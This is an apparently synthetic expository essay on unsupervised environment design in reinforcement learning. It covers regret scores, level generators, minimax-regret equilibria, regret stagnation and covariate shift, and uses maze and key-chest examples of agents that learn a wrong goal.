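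Generators can miss a distinguishing level that is in Θ because the search never produces it, as when the random program always puts the cheese in the corner and no edit moves it. The level may also be outside Θ, like the maze with a separate exit, which would expose a mouse that only wants the episode to end. In both cases, the generator finds little regret and training appears to have succeeded.

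A developer can check for the first problem by listing everything the level program can vary and confirming that the generator can change each one separately. The second problem is harder to check for because the developer has to think of features the program holds fixed. Jiang and colleagues warn that their methods cannot be expected to produce robust agents if the chosen parameters don't match the situations where people will use the agents, and they leave the choice of parameters as an open problem.

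### When the revealing levels need a rare combination

Even if a generator can change every feature, the important levels may require a particular combination of features. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) studied mazes with a key and a locked door. The agent needs the key only when the door blocks every route to the goal, which is rare in random mazes.

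The researchers trained agents on mazes of three sizes, then tested them on eight hand-designed mazes that required the key. All three methods in the table used the same score function. DEGen, the researchers' own method, learns to build levels instead of sampling them.

| Size of training mazes | PLR | ACCEL | DEGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 by 13 | 84% | 90% | 93% |
| 17 by 17 | 77% | 57% | 78% |
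| 21 by 21 | 43% | 31% | 80% |

Agents trained on the two larger maze sizes had half as many updates as those trained on the smallest, which may explain part of the drop after the first row. But the 17 by 17 and 21 by 21 runs used the same training settings, and PLR and ACCEL both did much worse at 21 by 21. Mead and colleagues attribute this to random sampling, which becomes less likely to produce useful levels as mazes grow.

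Editing did not help in the larger mazes, where ACCEL did worse than PLR. This may be because removing a single wall can open a way around the door, so many edited copies no longer require the key. In the cheese experiments, the edits were designed to preserve the feature that made a level distinguishing.

These results measure skill, because an agent that can't use the key fails. But a wrong goal might also be visible only when several features coincide, and a generator that rarely produces that combination would miss it for the same reason.

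### Generators that learn to build levels

A learned generator such as PAIRED's could in principle do better than random search, because it can learn which features produce regret and combine them. In practice, PAIRED's generator often settles on a narrow range of designs and leaves most of the level space unvisited.

Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, explain why. In a maze, the generator may have to set more than 169 parameters before it receives a single reward, so it has little information about which choices helped. Both agents also keep changing, so a design that earned a high reward may not earn one now. The generator tends to stop exploring before it has found the best designs. Its *entropy*, a measure of how random its choices are, falls sharply during training. In one experiment, its mazes had fewer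 and fewer walls as training went on.

PAIRED failed differently in a car-racing task, where the generator designs a track by placing 12 control points. The generator found simple tracks that the antagonist could drive and the protagonist could not. The protagonist never caught up, so these tracks kept producing regret and the generator had no incentive to make different ones. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks. Jiang and colleagues had seen the same problem and partly solved it by giving each agent a replay buffer, but these agents still did worse than those trained on random tracks.

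Mediratta and colleagues tried two main remedies. An *entropy bonus* rewards the generator and both agents for varying their choices. *Behaviour cloning* trains the protagonist to imitate the antagonist, and a two-way version also trains the antagonist to imitate the protagonist. They trained five agents with each method on mazes with 25 walls and tested them on 12 other mazes.

| Method | Average share of attempts solved |
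|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with one-way cloning | 18% |
| PAIRED with two-way cloning | 18% |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED with two-way cloning and entropy bonus | 39% |
| PAIRED with one-way cloning and entropy bonus | 59% |
| PLR⊥ | 64% |

The entropy bonus was the more important change, and the best combination roughly matched PLR⊥. The best setup varied by task. In mazes with up to 60 walls, the entropy bonus worked best without cloning. In car racing, two-way cloning with the bonus clearly beat PLR⊥.

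Neither remedy targets wrong goals. Cloning makes the two agents more alike, so it can't expose a mistake they share, such as going to the corner.

An entropy bonus encourages variety in general, which doesn't ensure variety in the feature that matters. A generator for the 25-wall mazes makes 27 placements, one for each wall, one for the agent and one for the goal, each with roughly the same number of options. If the generator made 26 of them at random and always put the goal in the same corner, it would still have about 96% of the maximum entropy, so the bonus would barely penalise it for leaving out every distinguishing level.

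Even a strong entropy bonus doesn't always produce enough variety. Mead and colleagues used one to train a generator that builds whole mazes in advance. Agents trained on its mazes solved 34% of ordinary test mazes, compared with 76% for agents trained on random mazes. The researchers attribute the gap largely to a lack of diversity.

PAIRED's agents did extremely poorly on the mazes with keys. The antagonist trains on the same levels as the protagonist, so neither learns to use the key. Both agents then score the same on levels that require it, so the generator gets no reward for building those levels.

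DEGen avoids some of these problems by filling in the maze as new squares come into the agent's view. The generator receives rewards throughout the episode instead of only at the end, and the agent's random choices and a random starting square add variety. Training takes about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL, and the method works only if the developer can specify which parts of the level the agent can see at each moment. That is easy in a grid maze but much harder in a three-dimensional game or a robot's surroundings.

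## Whether regret can be measured well enough to support a guarantee

A generator that produces a distinguishing level still has to identify it as one. Outside small mazes, measuring regret exactly would require an optimal policy for every level, so generators estimate it with score functions, and errors in these estimates leave gaps in the guarantee.

### Three scores on three levels

The two most common scores rely on the agent's critic, which predicts the remaining return. V(*t*) is its prediction at step *t* of a run that lasts *T* steps.

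- *Positive value loss* (PVL) measures how far a run exceeds the critic's predictions. The surprise at step *t* is δ(*t*) = reward(*t*) + γV(*t*+1) − V(*t*). At each step, PVL adds up the surprises from there on, with later ones counting for less, and replaces any negative total with zero. It then averages over the run: PVL = (1/*T*) Σₜ max(0, Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)^(*k*−*t*) δ(*k*)), where λ is a setting between 0 and 1.
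- *Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) compares the predictions with *R*max, the highest return the agent has ever had on that level: MaxMC = (1/*T*) Σₜ (*R*max − V(*t*)).
- *Learnability* is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of attempts in which the agent solves the level. Rutherford and colleagues explain it as the chance of a success to learn from, multiplied by the room left for improvement. It peaks at 0.25, when the agent solves the level half the time.

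Suppose success gives a reward of 1 and failure 0, there is no discounting, λ is 1, and the critic makes the same prediction at every step. PVL is then the average amount by which a run's reward exceeds the prediction, counting all other runs as zero. The table gives the scores for three solvable levels, first with a critic that predicts the true success rate and then with one that always predicts 0.8.

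| Level | True regret | Learnability | PVL, accurate critic | MaxMC, accurate critic | PVL, critic says 0.8 | MaxMC, critic says 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Never solved | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |

The bottom row shows the most serious problem for a guarantee about goals. A corner-seeking mouse never solves a maze with the cheese off its route, so its regret there is maximal, yet no score in that row is above zero. A maze that is impossible to solve because the cheese is walled in gets the same scores. Using these scores to exclude impossible levels therefore also excludes every level the agent has never solved.

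One accidental success raises the MaxMC score to nearly 1, because *R*max jumps to 1 while the critic still predicts a return near 0. PVL and learnability barely change, and both are about 0.01 if the mouse reaches the cheese once in 100 attempts. This may be why sampled regret worked as well as it did in the cheese mazes, where Abdel Sadek and colleagues used an estimate much like MaxMC and untrained mice could find cheese by wandering.

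The last two columns show the effect of a poor critic. If the critic always predicts 0.8, PVL is twice as high for the mastered level as for the half-solved one, so the generator would keep returning to a level from which the agent has nothing left to learn.

### What the scores select in practice

Rutherford and colleagues looked for this problem in a simulated robot that drives to a goal while avoiding collisions. The robot's laser reaches 6 metres on a map 11 metres square, so its critic's estimates often depend on parts of the map the robot can't see. The researchers ran the best agent trained with PLR and MaxMC on random levels and selected 2,500 of them, with equal numbers in each tenth of the range of success rates. They then ran the agent on these levels again and compared the scores with its success rate.

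MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that it ranked mastered levels alongside half-solved ones. Regret on a solvable level falls as success rises, so a score that rises with success tends to be higher where regret is lower. The researchers conclude that the common scores track success rather than regret, and suspect that the critic's poor predictions are the cause.

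The levels that the generators kept support the same conclusion as the slight correlation for one agent, which would be weak evidence on its own. Averaged over training, agents already succeeded in about 85% of attempts on the levels in PLR's store, and in 94% to 97% on those in ACCEL's. Mean learnability in these stores was 0.01 or 0.02, barely higher than in a random sample. When the researchers selected levels directly for learnability, the mean was 0.22.

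Choosing training levels by regret worked well when regret could be measured. One version of the experiment drew only solvable levels and scored each by the agent's failure rate, which is close to true regret in this task. Of the methods compared, only this one matched training on learnability, both on the agents' worst random levels and on hand-designed ones. Without first removing unsolvable levels, the same score filled training with them and the agents did poorly. The method therefore depended on knowing which levels are solvable, information that practical generators don't have.

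Replacing MaxMC with learnability inside PLR and ACCEL also improved the agents, which is further evidence that MaxMC was limiting these methods. But learnability indicates what an agent can learn next, and low learnability on every level does not bound regret. For example, a mouse that always gets the cheese when it is in the corner and never when it is elsewhere has zero learnability on every level, but it still has regret on the levels where it fails.

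### Newer scores

In January 2026, Mead and colleagues proposed *maximised negative advantage* (MNA), a way to find runs that went worse than they could have. At each point in a run, MNA adds the reward so far to the critic's prediction of the remaining reward, then takes the highest of these totals. If the environment is deterministic and the critic is accurate, the best possible return must be at least that high, because an agent could repeat the same actions up to that point and then follow the current policy. Subtracting the current policy's expected return gives a lower bound on regret.

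Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.3 at the start of a maze and 0.9 when the mouse is beside the cheese, but the mouse wanders off and runs out of time. Ignoring discounting, the mouse's regret is at least 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The positive value loss (PVL) for this run is zero because the return never exceeded the critic's predictions.

Real critics make mistakes, so MNA limits how far ahead it looks, combines several such limits, and averages over the run. An overconfident critic could still give an impossible level a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero on any level the agent has never solved. This again hides the mazes where a corner-seeking mouse has never reached the cheese.

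They compared the scores by the share of hand-designed test levels that agents solved. Sokoban is a puzzle game about pushing boxes into place.

| Task | Generator | PVL | MaxMC | MNA | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mazes | PLR | 75% | 83% | 92% | 76% |
| Plain mazes | ACCEL | 87% | 86% | 91% | 76% |
| Mazes that need a key | PLR | 3% | 29% | 84% | 52% |
| Mazes that need a key | ACCEL | 45% | 72% | 90% | 52% |
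| Sokoban | PLR | 13% | 36% | 36% | 0% |
| Sokoban | ACCEL | 16% | 51% | 21% | 0% |

In the key mazes, PLR with either older score did much worse than no ranking. MNA fixed that, but in Sokoban, ACCEL's result with MNA was less than half its result with MaxMC. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC may suit tasks where many of the levels that score above zero are already difficult, but nobody has a rule for predicting which score will work.

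A score that estimates regret poorly does more harm when a generator learns to maximise it. Each score is an average over the steps of a run, so DEGen, the researchers' own generator, can be rewarded for each building choice with the part of the score that comes from the steps before the next choice. When DEGen used MNA, the agents trained on its mazes solved 96% of the plain test mazes and 93% of the key mazes. When it used PVL or MaxMC, they did no better than agents trained on random mazes, and usually worse.

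PACE, which Yuan and colleagues published in May 2026, replaces regret with the size of a trial update to the policy's parameters θ:

score = ‖θ_new − θ_old‖² / α

For a small step, the improvement on a level is roughly the slope of the return multiplied by the step. If the step follows the slope exactly, the slope equals the step divided by the step size α, so the improvement is the squared length of the step divided by α. With α = 0.01 and a step of length 0.05, the predicted improvement is 0.0025 / 0.01 = 0.25. Yuan and colleagues present this as motivation, since real updates only roughly follow the slope.

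PACE agents solved an average of 83% of attempts on 12 hand-designed mazes, compared with 70% for the best rival method and 60% for domain randomisation. The researchers chose their training settings using the same 12 mazes, so these figures may be somewhat inflated. PACE also came first in Craftax, a survival game, although the paper's main text and appendix list different methods in second place.

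A policy can stop changing while its regret is still high, so its stability can't certify that regret is low. Once the critic has learned to predict no reward in mazes with the cheese in odd places, another failure there matches the prediction and barely changes the mouse's policy.

### Keys and chests

The earlier experiments on scores measured skill. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also showed how a poor regret estimate can preserve a wrong goal. In their third environment, a mouse picks up keys and uses one to open each chest. Each chest gives a reward of 1, and keys give none. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake still behaves much as intended. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so the same mouse wastes time collecting keys it can't use.

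Suppose the best route through a key-rich level opens chests on moves 10, 20 and 30, for a return of about 2.94. A mouse that first spends 40 moves collecting spare keys opens the chests on moves 50, 60 and 70 for a return of about 2.83, so its regret is about 0.12. If its detours leave time to open only one chest before the 128-move limit, its regret is about 2.

The researchers again compared exact regret with sampled regret, which is the mouse's highest return on a level minus its current average. Exact regret was harder to compute here because a program had to find the shortest paths between all the objects and compare 21,600 orders for collecting keys and opening chests.

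Under domain randomisation, mice kept overvaluing keys until about 10% of training levels were key-rich. ACCEL with exact regret produced mice that behaved as intended at every nonzero share of key-rich levels tested, down to one in 100,000. ACCEL with sampled regret did worse than both domain randomisation and the simpler PLR⊥.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute the failure to the scarcity of chests in key-rich levels, which makes a mouse unlikely to get a high return by chance. If a mouse has opened exactly one chest in every attempt at a key-rich level, its highest return and its average are both about 1. The sampled regret, which is the difference between them, is near zero, although the true regret is about 2. In an ordinary level, where the mouse usually opens three chests but sometimes only two, its highest return might be 2.9 and its average 2.6. The sampled regret of 0.3 is correct,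 but it ranks the ordinary level above the key-rich one, which would expose the mouse's goal.

ACCEL makes this mistake worse because it makes edited copies of the levels it ranks highly. In these experiments, the edits didn't change the number of keys and chests, so copies of ordinary levels were also ordinary and took up places in the store that could have gone to key-rich levels. When levels were ranked by exact regret, the same copying multiplied the key-rich levels. A more powerful generator is safer only if its score estimates regret accurately enough.

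### How accurate a score would have to be

A score can correlate well with regret and still be useless for a guarantee, because a guarantee depends on the score's worst error on any level. Suppose a score is always within 0.05 of true regret. The highest-scoring level then has regret within 0.10 of the maximum. If a generator finds that level and the agent is trained to within 0.02 of the best response, the bound for imperfect generators implies that the agent would lose at most 0.12 in use. None of the scores above comes with such a limit on its error, and on a solvable level that the agent never solves, the error can be as large as the entire range of returns.

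MaxMC, the sampled estimate in the chest experiment, and the comparison with a second agent in PAIRED all replace the best possible return with one that some agent has achieved, so apart from noise and critic error, they can only understate regret. MNA is designed to estimate a lower bound. A high score from any of these methods is good evidence of a weakness, but a low score doesn't certify that regret is low, because that requires an upper bound.

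An upper bound on regret is sometimes easy to compute without solving the maze. If the cheese is 12 squares from the mouse, counting across and down, no route can be shorter than 12 moves, so the best return is at most 0.989. A mouse that averages 0.97 there has a regret of at most 0.019. For a mouse that never reaches the cheese, the bound is 0.989, which could be its true regret, or the maze could be impossible and its regret zero. The developer can send those mazes to a planning program or a human player to check whether they can be solved. This takes more work than computing a score, but the work goes to the levels that current scores miss.

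### Low regret under the wrong reward

Even exact regret measures only the shortfall under the coded reward function, which, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge, may be wrong on distinguishing levels. If the coded return of every policy is within ρ of its intended return on every level, including rare ones, then regret under the intended goal is at most the coded regret plus 2ρ. For example, a coded regret of 0.02 and a ρ of 0.01 give a bound of 0.04.

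Designers often add small rewards for progress, as Rutherford and colleagues do for a robot that moves closer to its goal, but these rewards can change which policy is best. Suppose the designer of the chest environment adds 0.1 for each key to help the mouse learn. In levels with 3 keys and 10 chests this is harmless, because the mouse needs every key anyway. In the key-rich level above, the seven spare keys add almost 0.7 to the return and fetching them subtracts only 0.12, so the best policy under the coded reward is to hoard. A mouse that goes straight for the chests has high regret under that reward, so a regret-seeking generator would train it to hoard. The resulting certificate would be correct about the coded reward but would misrepresent what the designer wanted.

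Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain on rare levels and encourage safe behaviour there. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) had already proposed a way to represent that uncertainty in *Inverse Reward Design*. Their method treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, given the environments the designer had in mind. A candidate reward is plausible if the behaviour that the written reward produces in those environments would also score well under the candidate. The agent then plans for the worst case among the plausible candidates. In gridworld tests where the designer had written the reward without considering lava, agents using this method avoided lava when it appeared.

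If a designer had only key-scarce levels in mind, "chests only" and "chests plus a bonus for keys" would both remain plausible rewards. In the key-rich level, going straight for the chests earns at least 2.94 under either reward, while hoarding might earn only 2.83, so a mouse that maximizes its worst-case reward leaves the spare keys alone. A mouse that minimizes its worst-case regret hoards them, because hoarding loses at most 0.12 under either reward, while ignoring the spare keys could lose more than 0.5. Two reasonable kinds of caution therefore lead to opposite behavior, and no policy has zero regret under both rewards.

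Inverse reward design also needs a list of candidate rewards that includes the intended one, and a correct account of which environments the designer considered. Its reward estimates are most uncertain on levels unlike those environments, which are often the levels an adversarial generator searches for. That uncertainty could be useful during training. If the plausible rewards favour different behaviour on a level, the generator could hold the level back until a person has clarified the intended reward, for example by saying whether spare keys have any value.

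## What the equilibrium of the training game leaves untested

Mead and colleagues note that the guarantee for regret-seeking training holds only at a Nash equilibrium, which neural networks may never reach. This is true even if the generator can produce every level that matters and measures regret exactly, and the reward is correct. Even if the networks do reach an equilibrium, the agent may be useless on most levels, or may have learned the wrong probabilities for things it can't observe.

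### Why training may never settle

Some algorithms provably approach an equilibrium in some games between two players with opposed interests. The error of one such algorithm, counterfactual regret minimisation, shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* after *T* rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds make the error ten times smaller. But *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that when a neural network replaces the algorithm's table of situations, the network's inaccuracy sets a floor on the guaranteed error that more rounds don't lower.

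*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) explains why PAIRED's theory doesn't carry over to neural networks. The theory assumes that the agent mixes a finite set of deterministic policies in any proportions. Expected regret is linear in those proportions, so the minimax theorem applies. Real training adjusts network weights instead, and regret as a function of the weights has many peaks and valleys. The minimax theorem doesn't cover such functions, and optimisation theory gives no general guarantee that training will find an equilibrium.

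The training game may have no equilibrium. In the example of the two one-way doors that the mouse can't tell apart, suppose the mouse's network can represent only fixed choices. A generator that moves second can then always put the cheese behind the other door, for a regret of 1. If the generator moves first, its best option is to use each door half the time, for a regret of 0.5. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call this difference the *minimax gap*. The gap is 0.5 here, and it falls to zero if the mouse can choose at random, because the game then has an equilibrium.

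Even when an equilibrium exists, training can circle it without settling there. The mouse favours the left door, the generator moves the cheese to the right, the mouse follows, and the generator moves it back. A simple model is a game where the agent adjusts *x* to make *x* × *y* small while the generator adjusts *y* to make it large. The equilibrium is at *x* = *y* = 0. If both sides take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, the distance from (*x*, *y*) to the equilibrium grows by about 0.5% per step, reaching about 145 times its starting value after 1,000 steps.

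### A training game that provably settles

Monette and colleagues change the game so that they can prove convergence. Their generator is a list of probabilities, one for each level in a fixed, finite set, instead of a neural network. The agent, with weights *x*, and the generator, with probabilities *y*, play:

min over *x*, max over *y* of Σᵢ *y*ᵢ × regret(π_*x*, θᵢ) + α × entropy(*y*)

The entropy term rewards the generator for spreading its probability over many levels. The generator's best response is to pick each level with probability proportional to e^(regret/α). Suppose α is 0.05 and the agent has a regret of 0.3 on one level and zero on 3,999 others. The generator then picks that one level about 9% of the time, whereas without the entropy term it would always pick it.

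The generator also learns faster than the agent. In the model game, the entropy term corresponds to subtracting α*y*²/2 from the generator's payoff, which makes *y* = *x*/α its best reply. If the generator learns fast enough to stay near that reply, each step the agent takes moves *x* closer to zero, so the circling stops.

Monette and colleagues prove that this method finds a policy where, against the generator's best reply, the slope of the objective is below any chosen ε. The number of steps can grow as 1/ε⁴, so halving ε may take 16 times as many steps. The proof covers the best policy found during the run, which may not be the last one. That policy and the generator's best reply form a *first-order* equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain much by following its slope a short way.

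A Nash equilibrium rules out every profitable change, including large ones. A first-order equilibrium doesn't, so it can include a mouse with the wrong goal. Suppose one weight *w* controls whether the mouse goes to cheese outside the corner, which it does with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)). Ignoring discounting, its return is *p*, and the slope of that return with respect to *w* is *p*(1 − *p*), the same expression as the learnability score. If *p* is 0.001, the slope is about 0.001 and the regret is 0.999. This mouse satisfies the first-order condition for any ε above 0.001, so the theorem's limit on the slope can't certify that regret is low.

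The proof also covers only the levels in the fixed set. The algorithm scores every level in it before each update, so the set can't be very large. The experiments used 4,000 levels. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, a random set of 4,000 has a 96% chance of containing none. In that case, a corner-seeking mouse with no regret on those levels would be at a perfect equilibrium.

The guarantee doesn't cover the agents with the best results, because they were trained with the practical version, which departs from the theory. This version can replace low-scoring levels with new random ones during training, and it uses a more elaborate learning algorithm and optimiser. It can also rank levels by learnability, which breaks the exact opposition between the two players that the proof requires. Monette and colleagues made such changes because following the theory strictly gave worse results.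 In standard mazes, their practical version with exact regret did much better than other methods on the hardest solvable levels. In XLand-Minigrid, a more varied set of grid tasks, it beat earlier methods only when it used learnability.

### When the agent loses its ability to learn

A developer who can't prove convergence might stop training once the scores level off. In November 2026, *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* gave a reason to distrust that plateau. When agents trained for 2 billion steps with prioritised level replay in Kinetix, a large family of simulated physics tasks, their networks' weights kept growing. In the more complex tasks, the critic became worse at ranking situations by how well they would turn out, and the network's internal representations of different situations became more alike.

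In the most complex tasks, the generator kept giving high priority to levels that the agent rarely solved and was learning little from. Those levels might have been impossible to improve on, or the agent might have lost the ability to improve. The results of two changes to the agent's training support the second explanation, at least in part. The first change caps the size of the critic's weights after every update, and the second has the critic predict probabilities for ranges of return instead of a single number. Together they improved results under four methods of choosing levels, without changing those methods. On the simplest tasks, the ordinary agent's return fell when training was extended to 5 billion steps, while the return of the agent with these changes kept rising.

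The study doesn't establish which of these symptoms causes the decline, and it covers only Kinetix and one learning algorithm. But it shows that an agent can stop improving on levels where a healthier learner would have continued, so a plateau in regret is weak evidence of an equilibrium.

### An equilibrium that ignores ordinary levels

Reaching an equilibrium can leave the agent badly trained. Beukman and colleagues demonstrate this in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* with a level space that contains ordinary mazes and T-shaped ones. In a T-maze, the goal is at the end of one arm, but the agent can't see which. Choosing the correct arm earns 1 and choosing the wrong one earns −1. In an ordinary maze, reaching the goal earns up to 0.9 and failing earns 0.

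Suppose the agent goes left with probability *p*. If the goal is on the left, its average return is 2*p* − 1, so its regret is 2(1 − *p*). If the goal is on the right, its regret is 2*p*. The two regrets always add up to 2, so the larger one is at least 1 for any agent. Choosing each direction with equal probability makes both exactly 1. The table compares three agents, ignoring the penalty for slowness in ordinary mazes.

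| Agent | Largest regret in T-mazes | Largest regret in ordinary mazes | Largest regret overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses in T-mazes, solves every ordinary maze | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guesses in T-mazes, fails every ordinary maze | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Always goes left in T-mazes, solves every ordinary maze | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Minimax regret rates the first two agents as equally good and rejects the third. Suppose 1% of levels in use are T-mazes, with the goal on the left as often as on the right. The agent that always goes left and the agent that solves ordinary mazes but guesses in T-mazes both earn about 0.89 on average. The agent that fails every ordinary maze earns an average of 0.

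The generator doesn't correct this failure, because the agent's regret is always higher in the T-mazes. At equilibrium it picks each T-maze half the time and never picks an ordinary maze, so the agent never trains in the mazes where it could improve. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*. A mouse could keep the wrong goal in the same way, since its regret in distinguishing mazes, at most 0.9, would always be lower than in the T-mazes.

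An entropy term delays stagnation but doesn't prevent it. With α = 0.05 and equal numbers of the two kinds of maze, ordinary mazes with a regret of 0.9 would get about 12% of the training. Once the agent had reduced its regret on them to 0.5, that share would fall to about 0.005%.

When Beukman and colleagues made half of the random levels T-mazes and ranked levels by exact regret, PLR⊥ ended up training almost entirely on T-mazes, and its agents did poorly on ordinary mazes. They designed these experiments to produce stagnation and acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that current scores measure regret imperfectly, so more accurate scores could make stagnation more common.

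The same problem could affect language models. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes training environments as programs and also learns to solve them. The system estimates regret as the model's score with a hint minus its score without one. If an environment hid a random four-digit code that the hint revealed, the model could never close that gap by learning, and the estimated regret would stay high. The paper describes its environments as fully observed, which would exclude this case, but its sample environment is a game of guessing a hidden word.

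### Playing the game again on the remaining levels

Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter target, *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret* (BLP), which specifies how the agent should behave on levels that the first equilibrium ignores.

1. Solve the ordinary minimax regret game. The generator ends up choosing only T-mazes, and the agent guesses.
2. Remove the T-mazes from the generator's options, and freeze the agent's behaviour in every sequence of observations and actions that its policy can produce there.
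3. Solve the game again for the remaining levels, letting the agent change only its unfrozen behaviour. Ordinary mazes look different from T-mazes, so the agent can learn to solve them.
4. Repeat until the successive generators have chosen every level.

BLP therefore rules out the agent that fails every ordinary maze while keeping the original limit on regret. It doesn't always achieve the lowest possible regret on the remaining levels, though, because if an ordinary maze opened with the same view as a T-maze, the agent would have to begin it with the frozen behaviour.

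Beukman and colleagues use a betting game to show that minimising the largest regret afresh after every observation can ruin the overall guarantee. An agent must bet $100 on whether it is in level A or level B, after seeing a signal that is correct 99% of the time. Following the signal wins an average of $98 in either level, for a regret of $2. But an agent that recalculates after the signal considers only the worst remaining case. Because either level is still possible, it bets at random, wins nothing on average and has a regret of $100. Freezing the behaviour from earlier rounds prevents this.

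The ReMiDi algorithm approximates BLP with a series of level buffers. It fills the first as PLR⊥ does, then rejects any new level that the agent can't tell apart from the levels in earlier buffers. It trains a single network and updates it only on the parts of a run that look different from earlier levels. This gives the agent practice in ordinary mazes again, and ReMiDi agents solved more of them than PLR⊥ agents did.

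ReMiDi also helped simulated robots whose possible training levels included an impossible guessing task with very large rewards. A four-legged robot trained with ReMiDi scored 257 at ordinary walking, compared with −50 when trained with PLR⊥. A two-legged robot scored 344 with ReMiDi and 126 with PLR⊥.

BLP requires an equilibrium in every round, and there could be as many rounds as levels. ReMiDi runs each round for a fixed time and then treats it as converged. The maze experiments used four rounds. ReMiDi also requires computing which observations earlier levels could have produced. This was possible to do exactly in the small environments tested, but would be hard in a complicated one.

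### Learning the wrong odds

If an agent can't see some feature of a level, its best choice depends on how common each possibility is. A generator that favours certain levels changes those frequencies during training. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. They show that if training includes every possibility that occurs in use, the shift can change the best policy only when the agent's observations leave the hidden feature uncertain.

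In the main example, the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct on each level, and nothing indicates which. A correct apple earns 3, a correct banana earns 10, and the wrong fruit earns nothing. In deployment, the apple is correct 70% of the time. An agent that always eats the apple averages 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, and one that always eats the banana averages 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the banana is the better choice.

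Eating apples becomes the better choice when the apple is correct on more than 10/13 of levels (about 77%). A generator that raises the share of apple levels in training from 70% to 80% therefore trains the agent to eat apples, which increases its average regret in use by 0.9 per level. A regret-seeking generator favors apple levels while the agent always eats bananas, because the agent then has a regret of 3 on apple levels and none on banana levels. Once the agent switches to apples, its regret on banana levels is 10, so the generator switches to banana levels.

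At equilibrium, the generator makes the apple correct 10/13 of the time, and the agent eats it 3/13 of the time. The agent's regret is then about 2.3 on both kinds of level, which is lower than the banana-eater's largest regret of 3. But with the real odds, the agent earns about 2.8 on average and the banana-eater earns 3, so a certificate based on the largest regret would favour the equilibrium agent even though it earns less.

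An agent that has learned the wrong odds can also mislead an observer who is trying to infer its reward function. Suppose the agent values a correct apple 30% as much as a correct banana, and eats apples because it learned that they are correct 80% of the time. An observer who assumes that it knows the real odds, 70%, will conclude that 0.7 × (apple's value) is at least 0.3 × (banana's value), so the apple must be worth at least 43% as much as the banana. The agent's choices in this task can't show whether it overvalues apples or overestimates how often they are correct.

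A generator can mislead the agent even more by breaking the link between a visible clue and the hidden feature. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning*, study a version of Sokoban where pushing a box to the goal earns 10 if a hidden variable is 0 and loses 10 if it is 1. The box is normally yellow in the first case and blue in the second, and blue is three times as common. If a generator simplifies the game by making every box yellow, the colour carries no information, and pushing a box to the goal earns an average of 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5. The agent therefore learns never to push a box, which could look like a wrong goal.

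Li and colleagues prove a condition for when a generator can safely change a feature. Roughly, given the agent's current observations and action, the change must provide no further information about later rewards. Changing the starting positions in Sokoban meets this condition, but changing the box's colour doesn't. Applying the condition requires a causal diagram of the environment.

### Correcting the odds during training

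The simplest correction is to stop the generator from choosing the hidden feature and sample it at its real frequencies instead. Jiang and colleagues call this *naive grounding*. In the fruit task, the generator could still vary the number of rooms, but the apple stayed correct 70% of the time. Agents trained this way learned to eat bananas and crossed more rooms than agents trained by domain randomisation. Agents trained with ordinary PLR⊥ did worst, and the apple's frequency in their training levels fluctuated widely.

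Naive grounding works less well if the agent needs practice with a rare hidden feature. In a driving task, any section of track may have invisible black ice, where the car can't brake or accelerate. Ice covers about 6% of the average track in use, so an agent that sees only realistic tracks gets little practice on it, but training mainly on icy tracks may make the agent too cautious on normal ones.

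SAMPLR, the method of Jiang and colleagues, lets the generator choose icy tracks but corrects what the agent learns from them. Before each step, a second simulator copies the car's position and motion. It then resamples the ice on the track ahead, using the real odds given the ice the car has already met. The agent learns from the outcome of its action in this second simulator.

Suppose the generator has put ice on 60% of a track, and 12 of the first 20 sections were icy. The researchers' model starts with a prior equivalent to having seen 1 icy section in 16, so the updated chance of ice on each section ahead is (1 + 12)/(16 + 20), or about 36%. The agent practices on ice, but it expects only as much ice ahead as the same experience would imply on a real track.

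The table gives average returns on Formula 1 tracks that the agents had not seen.

| Ice on the track | Domain randomisation | PLR⊥ | PLR⊥ with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real odds (about 6% on average) | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding under the real odds of ice and did better on icier tracks. Ordinary PLR⊥ did worst throughout. It showed the agent less ice than domain randomisation did, probably because ice-free tracks offer higher returns and therefore more regret, so too much ice does not explain its poor results. A developer may not be able to predict even whether a generator will make a condition more or less common than it really is.

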